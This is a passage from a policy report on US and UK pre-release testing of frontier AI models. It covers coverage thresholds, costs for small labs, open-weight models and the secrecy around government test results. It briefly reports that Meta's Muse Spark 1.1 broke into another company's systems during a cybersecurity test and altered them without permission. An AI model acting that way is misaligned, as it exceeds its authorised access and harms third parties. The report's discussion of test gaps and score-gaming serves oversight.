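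| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, basic duties: more than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| State laws, full duties: also more than $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's first test for large developers: more than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal: at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year on training | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
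| EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Covered | Covered, with simpler terms | Only if the Commission designates the model |
| Executive Order 14409: classified hacking threshold | Probably covered | Unknown until tested | Possibly covered, if anyone tests it |
| August framework: closed models with state-of-the-art abilities | Probably covered | Unclear | Not covered |

Birch has a model in the same class as Alder's, but no state will receive regular reports on how Birch uses it internally. New York's first test would have treated Birch as a large developer, but the amendment that brought New York into line with California removed it from that group. The test from Americans for Responsible Innovation would include Birch again, because it counts what a lab spends on training instead of what customers pay. A spending test is better for this purpose, since a lab that can pay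 for a $280 million training run can also afford a safety framework.

Cedar meets no test based on computing, revenue or spending. The order could cover its model, but the framework for carrying out the order excludes open-weight models. The EU could designate the model, but probably only after someone noticed what it could do.

California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that the state may then need another law. The legislature left them out in 2025 to avoid burdening small companies. That was reasonable when only the most expensive models seemed dangerous, but it becomes harder to justify as dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop.

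### The weight of fixed costs

Covering Birch and Cedar on the same terms as Alder would create a different problem. Much of the cost of working with a government is nearly the same for a lab of any size, so it takes up a larger share of a smaller lab's budget.

Suppose a lab spends $2 million a year to be able to handle classified information: $1.2 million on four employees with security clearances and $800,000 on secure rooms. These figures are hypothetical.

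| Lab | Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $10 billion | 0.02% |
| Birch | $50 million | 4% |
| Cedar | $2 million | 100% |

The burden on staff time is just as uneven. If a lab has to assign ten engineers to help government testers for a month, that is a sixth of Birch's workforce but only 0.25% of Alder's, assuming Alder has 4,000 employees.

Birch also has less to gain from some of this spending. Alder can use its cleared staff for military contracts as well as for briefings and tests, while Birch might need them only a few times a year. Without help, many small labs would sensibly choose not to take part, and officials would learn nothing from them.

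New York will charge the expenses of its new AI office to large developers in proportional shares, so a small lab like Birch would not have to help fund it. Dealing with the office could still be expensive for Birch.

### Five remedies

The cheapest remedy is for CAISI to publish a standard contract that covers confidentiality, liability, who may see the model and when officials must delete it. A small lab could then sign in a few days instead of paying lawyers to negotiate. Drafting the contract would cost the government little, since it already has five agreements to work from. CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements after the change of administration, so the contract should also specify what happens when policy changes. Signing wouldn't guarantee testing, though, because CAISI has so few employees that it might sign agreements with 20 small labs and have time to test only two of their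 models.

Shared secure computing would cut the fixed costs. The government could run one site where small labs bring models for testing and a few cleared specialists work for all of them. If ten labs shared a site that cost $6 million a year, each would pay $600,000 instead of $2 million. That would still be 1.2 percent of Birch's revenue, and Cedar would need free access. SB 53 has set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but a cluster for researchers would need much stronger security before a lab could trust it with an unreleased model. Holding several labs' models would also make a shared site a better target for thieves, so the site should delete each model as soon as testing ends.

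Government-paid testing would help the smallest labs most, because Cedar can't afford even a subsidised share of a secure site. IFP's formula for CAISI's costs comes to about $456,000 per employee, including computing and contracts. A team of six that tested only small labs' models would cost about $2.7 million a year, which is a small sum for the government but more than a quarter of CAISI's $10 million budget. Officials would miss labs like Cedar if they helped only those that seemed important, but accepting every lab would mean spending months on harmless models. A short automated test for every applicant would let the team focus on the few models that did well on it.

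Duties could also grow with a model's abilities. A lab of any size might start by running a public hacking test and sending in the score. If the score was high, the government would run its own test, and the lab would take on the full set of duties only if the model did well on that too. Cedar would then have very little to do for most of its models and a great deal for one of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on abilities, with CAISI's help, and to use one based on computing power until then.

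Someone would have to keep the public test up to date, and a lab could cheat to get a low score. Even an honest lab might get a low score because it gave the model poor tools. CAISI could repeat a random sample of the tests, so that a lab that cheated would risk getting caught. Small labs would also need a guarantee that a high score won't lead to an open-ended delay. Otherwise, they would have a reason not to try for a high score.

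Finally, certified outside assessors could do some of the work that CAISI has no staff for. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but only for large developers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 because the auditing industry was "nascent", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that no healthy market exists yet. It proposes that the government do all the examinations at first and bring in private assessors only for risks where enough qualified ones exist.

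Its plan has labs pay their fees into a fund that the regulator controls, so assessors do not depend directly on the labs they examine. It would also cap the share of an assessor's income that comes from any one lab. If the cap were 20 percent, an assessor would need at least five clients, so a rule that covers only a handful of the largest labs could support very few assessors. Extending lighter audits to labs like Birch would create more clients, but while assessors are scarce, the largest labs can outbid smaller ones for their time. The regulator could address this by reserving some assessors' hours for small labs and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

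The government should start with a standard agreement and a free automated test, because it could offer both within months, while shared computing and outside assessors would take years to set up.

### Do the channels protect the largest labs?

Nolan reported that small and open-source labs worry the government's safety framework will entrench closed models that are "government-approved". A bank choosing between Alder's tested model and Birch's untested one may pick Alder's because that choice is easier to defend, even if Birch's model is safer. OpenAI's proposal to keep federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised evaluation would turn this preference into a rule for government customers. Birch would then lose sales whenever CAISI had no time to test its model.

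Regular contact gives the large labs other advantages. They hear about new rules first, comment on drafts and help officials decide how to test models. An official who has worked with Alder for two years will probably return its calls sooner. The Center for American Progress has warned that a president could favour one lab over its competitors, and a small lab would have less money and fewer allies to resist this.

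Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent AI regulator that could make this worse. According to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), an article from the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, it would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Companies would have a large say in safety reviews. If votes or fees depended on size, the five largest labs could set the rules for all the others.

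But so far the large labs have also borne most of the burden. The government delayed OpenAI's model and restricted two of Anthropic's, while small labs released theirs without interference. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework who said that it would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that a framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to TechCentral.ie. Some observers told Nolan that the exemption could benefit companies trying to catch up.

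There is little evidence yet that official contact has caused small labs to lose customers. The argument about influence is stronger, because the government discussed the rules with some companies and hid them from others.

The opposite worry is that exempting small labs leaves a gap in oversight. The invented example of Cedar shows how this could happen, but no publicly known disaster has come from a model that a small lab trained cheaply. The clearest real example of a gap involves a large company, Meta. In August 2026, it disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and changed things there without permission. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. Meta had no publicly known CAISI agreement, and the new framework might not have covered its models. Oversight based on company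 size would have covered Meta whether or not it volunteered.

The government can address both worries more easily if it separates the benefits of its channels from the duties. Published rules, threat warnings and a named official to call should be available to every lab, since this would help small labs and large ones would lose only their privileged access. Heavy duties should depend on what a model can do and how much the lab spent on it. This would remove much of the large labs' advantage without imposing Alder's paperwork on every startup. Some advantage would remain, because officials will always spend more time with the labs that have the strongest models.

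### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall them after release. Once Cedar publishes a model's parameters, a criminal can keep a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards.

Publication helps outsiders study a model because they can keep testing the same version for years. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that openness can make a model easier to evaluate and harder to control.

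The administration's position on open-weight models has been unsettled. On August 4 it told companies that the framework exempted them. The next day *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cited informed sources who said exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped. By August 13 the White House was preparing to bring open-weight models into the testing framework, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). Without a published text, a small open-weight lab can't tell whether open-weight models were added.

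One argument for the exemption was that open models were weaker. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that they did not yet match the most advanced American products. This suggests that few open models would pass the threshold, but it is a weak reason to exempt those that do. A capability test would already exclude harmless models.

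Some companies in this debate have a financial reason for their position, though that doesn't make them wrong. Guancha reported that 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, had signed a letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. Google, xAI and Anthropic had not signed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of both open and closed models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to a closed one.

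Competition with China is a better argument, since Chinese labs would probably stay out of a voluntary review. But the government has other ways to deal with their models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered requiring American companies that host these models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. It also considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist that could cut off American access to the models. Such rules could keep Chinese models out of banks and hospitals, but they wouldn't stop a hacker from running a downloaded copy.

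A review of American open-weight models would therefore reduce the danger without removing it. It is worth doing if it is short and few models need it. Cedar could run the public hacking test, see the high score and call CAISI before publishing anything. Because users could retrain the model after release, testers would have to retrain it too, which makes the test slower and more expensive than one for a closed model. If the model proved dangerous, Cedar could hold back the parameters and offer the model through its own website while software makers repaired the flaws the model had found. Hosting the model would take computing power that Cedar may not have, so the government might have to lend it some.

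That delay would let defenders repair particular flaws, but the model could still find new ones. If the model remained too dangerous, Cedar would have to keep it closed or publish a weaker version. Under a voluntary system, Cedar could also ignore the advice and publish the model anyway.

Websites that host models could provide a second check, for example by running an automated hacking test on each new upload and alerting CAISI to a high score before listing the model. A determined developer could use another website, but the test would catch a lab like Cedar that didn't know what its model could do. Congress could also allow release to be delayed briefly, under a court's supervision, for the few models that pass a high threshold. The case for a delay is stronger for an eight-person lab's open model than for a large lab's closed one, because the large lab can correct its mistake after release.

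## What Congress, the public and allied governments get to see

Government testers can make mistakes or come under political pressure. Whether anyone notices depends on who else sees their results.

### How far one test result travels

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model from Alder, the invented lab with $10 billion in revenue. The testers find a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, and the model then writes a working attack on the software in hospital infusion pumps.

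Alder would normally hear about the finding first, because only Alder can fix the safeguards. It might hear less if the NSA had made it under Executive Order 14409. According to Senator Budd's office, the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

CAISI can also send the finding to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. CISA needs to know about the pumps, but not how Alder trained the model. Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, so an official worried about breaking the law may send too little. If the test used classified material, every recipient also needs a clearance and a reason to see it.

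No public rule requires CAISI to send the result to Congress. Members of Congress don't need security clearances. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold some records from the public, but it doesn't authorize them to withhold records from Congress. Still, an agency can ignore a letter from a single member. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only with the support of its chair or majority.

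Different committees also oversee different testers. The science and commerce committees mainly oversee CAISI's work, and the intelligence and armed services committees mainly oversee the NSA's. By law, the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but lawyers could dispute whether testing an American company's product counts as one. A member of Congress who knows CAISI's work well may therefore never see the NSA's result for the same model.

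An allied government would see the finding only if American officials approved it for foreign release and their agreement with Alder allowed them to share its confidential information. The ally could instead ask Alder for access and run its own test.

Researchers and the public are the last to learn about the test. Alder might describe it when it launches the model, but it has more reason to describe the tests that went well. CAISI could publish a report. Otherwise, people can file a FOIA request, but the law exempts classified records and confidential business information. If Alder's contract is a cooperative research and development agreement, the type that CAISI signed with OpenMined, the government can also withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

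FOIA is slow even for ordinary records. The backlog of requests reached a new high in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A lab may have replaced a model by the time an agency answers a request about it.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, reportedly because of growing concern that advanced models could help people carry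 out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The White House did not publicly confirm the instruction. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked the administration on June 26 to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocking of the reports and the reported removal of documents about CAISI's agreements with labs. He also criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. He asked for answers by September 1, but the department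 does not appear to have replied publicly.

Some information still became public despite the halt. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's story. During the summer, NIST published cyber results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, including how far it got at each stage of building an exploit. According to Khanna's letter, CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI is still publishing testing methods, such as its November draft on measuring uplift.

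It is unclear whether reports on American models have resumed. They were never common, and the public had seen reports on only some of CAISI's evaluations, so the June instruction tightened an existing practice of limited disclosure. CAISI would find it hard to resume publishing against the White House's wishes, since its staff now report there informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

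Sometimes the public is told a conclusion without the evidence for it, as when CAISI praised Anthropic's safeguards in June. A hospital choosing a model would also need to know which attacks CAISI had tried and how often they worked.

### The lawsuit over the August framework

Axios reported in August that the White House planned to show its testing framework only to participating companies. Executive Order 14409 does not require officials to publish it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that a coalition from the left and right called for its publication. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished.

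Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group complains that the government has disclosed neither the companies involved nor the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the useful text, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

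The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On October 30, Cairncross's office refused to release any of them, despite an agreement in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The office had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

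| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber information-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

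Even this list shows that the messages to labs run from June 25, the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners, to September 17. They identify partners cleared to use a "covered model" before release, so officials have apparently applied that label at least once. The only record the government cited on its legal authority for the framework is the draft order, dated nine days before Trump signed the final version.

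Some of the grounds look weak. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but earlier press accounts described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the accounts may have been wrong. The 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats, so it seems a poor fit for rules that the government wrote itself. The business confidentiality claim is more convincing for the partners' names, because officials took them from labs' customer lists. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims in the case documents it reviewed.

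### What secrecy protects

Publishing the prompt that defeated Alder's safeguards would be dangerous, because a criminal could copy it within minutes. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because labs may train later models on them.

Test results can expose trade secrets and may help a foreign spy decide which model to steal. If labs expect officials to publish every embarrassing result, they may offer less access, especially while testing is voluntary.

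These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, but they don't justify hiding everything. Officials could treat each kind of information differently:

| Information | Harm from publishing it | What officials could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and test questions | Attackers copy them; labs train on them | The type of attack and how often it worked |
| Scores of an unreleased model | Competitors and spies learn how strong it is | Broad score ranges when the model comes out |
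| Names of trusted partners | Reveals customers and gives hackers a list of targets | Selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry |
| The framework | May reveal how the government protects models | The text without its security details |

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can find mistakes that testers miss. Suppose CAISI's software stops each attempt after 50 steps, but Alder's model usually needs 80 to complete an attack. CAISI would record repeated failures and might conclude that the model was safe. An outside researcher who read the test method could notice the step limit without seeing any test questions.

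Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, especially in the choice of trusted partners. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that keeping the criteria secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners corruptly, but the public has no records to check this.

The framework is officially voluntary, and many developers release models without it, so Allen goes too far in saying that the executive branch chooses which companies can release their products. But the government's actions in June showed that officials can influence a launch without a licensing law, which makes it reasonable to ask what standards they use.

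Buyers also lose useful information. If CAISI reports mainly on Chinese models, an American hospital can learn about DeepSeek's flaws but not whether a closed American model has the same ones. With no published test of the American model, the hospital may assume that model is safer. Independent researchers cannot build on methods that CAISI does not publish, and may spend months repeating its work.

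### Partial disclosure

For each test, CAISI could publish a one-page summary that gives the model version, the type of access, the number of days, the risks tested and whether the lab fixed the problems CAISI found. If every summary had the same format, neither the lab nor the government could easily leave out bad news. Readers could not catch the 50-step error from these summaries unless they also listed the main limits of each test.

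Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they describe it publicly. CAISI could do the same for jailbreaks, though some also work on later models and would have to stay secret longer. The release date should be automatic, and any extension should require a written reason. The June instruction reportedly lasted until the government had carried out the executive order, which gave it no clear end date.

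Closed briefings would let members of Congress learn facts that are too dangerous to publish. Lawmakers were already calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Quarterly briefings could cover all test results, every partner that officials rejected and every request to delay a launch. Both parties should attend, because the president's party may not want to press the White House. But members often have few technical staff with clearances, and they couldn't easily tell voters about a secret abuse.

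Inspectors general could look more closely, because they investigate their own departments with broad access to records and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Commerce inspector general could compare CAISI's files with what CAISI told labs and the public. The tests under Executive Order 14409 would be harder to investigate. The departments of Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security run that process, and their secretaries can block some investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must be notified.

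The White House, where Cairncross's office handled the records about trusted partners, has no inspector general. If decisions move there from CAISI, an inspector general can no longer review them. Inspectors general are not secure in their jobs either. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

Independent reviewers would bring more technical skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims rely on tests by the labs or by firms that the labs choose. Such a body could also check a sample of CAISI's tests, with full access to the questions, and publish only its conclusions. Its reviewers would need funding that neither the labs nor the White House could cut off after an unwelcome finding.

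The standard summaries and regular briefings would be the quickest improvements, because neither needs a new institution. Inspectors general and independent reviewers are better suited to checking whether the summaries and briefings are true.

### UK AISI's access

UK AISI, founded in 2023, is better funded than CAISI and can repeat much of its work. It tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with labs. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026, similar to the one it has with CAISI, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

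UK AISI also publishes some of its work. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, so other researchers can use the same tools. In October 2026, it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

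UK AISI has no legal right to access an unreleased American model. The AI Act lets the European Union's AI Office demand documents and evaluate models itself. Those powers mainly help with models on the European market, so they are a poor substitute for access before release.

### Washington's request to test first

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. The aim was reportedly to secure American systems before partners got the models.

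Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The company had announced that only some US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. Little of this dispute is on the record:

| Claim | Who supported it | Who would not comment or did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| The White House asked labs to wait | An unnamed US official and an unnamed British official | The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic |
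| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete | Anthropic declined to comment to Politico |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report of October 11 | Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The US official told Politico that testing in the US first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". For years, however, labs had let UK AISI test models before release. Either the policy was recent, or it had previously left UK AISI enough time to test.

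The reversal came within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Straits Times of a Telegraph story, reports that American labs could again give Britain early access without angering the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) explains that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. None of these accounts establishes whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

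Butcher calls the original request an order, while the other accounts call it a request. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had lost the use of two models to export controls in June. UK AISI could lose access again just as quickly, because both the request and its withdrawal were informal.

Britain is also looking for information that doesn't depend on Washington. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches. These reports would help British officials respond to an attack, but they would arrive too late to change the model that caused it.

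### Testing alone and testing together

A second government's testing team can catch what the first one misses. If each team has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular dangerous ability, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they instead use similar tools, and each team misses the ability 60 percent of the time when the other does, that chance rises to 18 percent. Britain and the United States therefore gain most if they share their results but develop some of their tests separately.

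Two teams will also raise more false alarms than one. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling a harmless model dangerous, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will do so, again assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Comparing results helps here too, because if only one team gets a model to attack the hospital pumps, the other can repeat the test with the same prompts and tools. The disagreement may come from a bug, a different version of the model or a more skilful tester.

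The order of testing affects how much governments can do together before a model is released. Suppose a lab provides a model 30 days before release, and the American and British governments each need 20 days to test it. If they test at the same time, they have ten days left to compare results and help with repairs. If Britain has to wait until the Americans finish, its results will arrive ten days after release. In that case, a US-first rule would prevent the better-funded British institute's results from informing the launch decision.

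The White House has some reason for caution. Giving another government access adds a possible source of leaks, and a British tester might find a flaw in an American military system before the Americans have repaired it. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that labs' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But UK AISI can test a model through the lab's service, so its access need not create another copy of the parameters to steal.

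The United States and Britain could agree to start testing on the same day and to tell each other about urgent flaws within 24 hours. The United States could keep a short head start for questions about its own military systems. A written agreement should also settle what each side may publish, or the more secretive government could prevent both from publishing their joint results. Britain could still publish its own methods and broad conclusions, which would give Congress and the American public something to compare with their own government's account.
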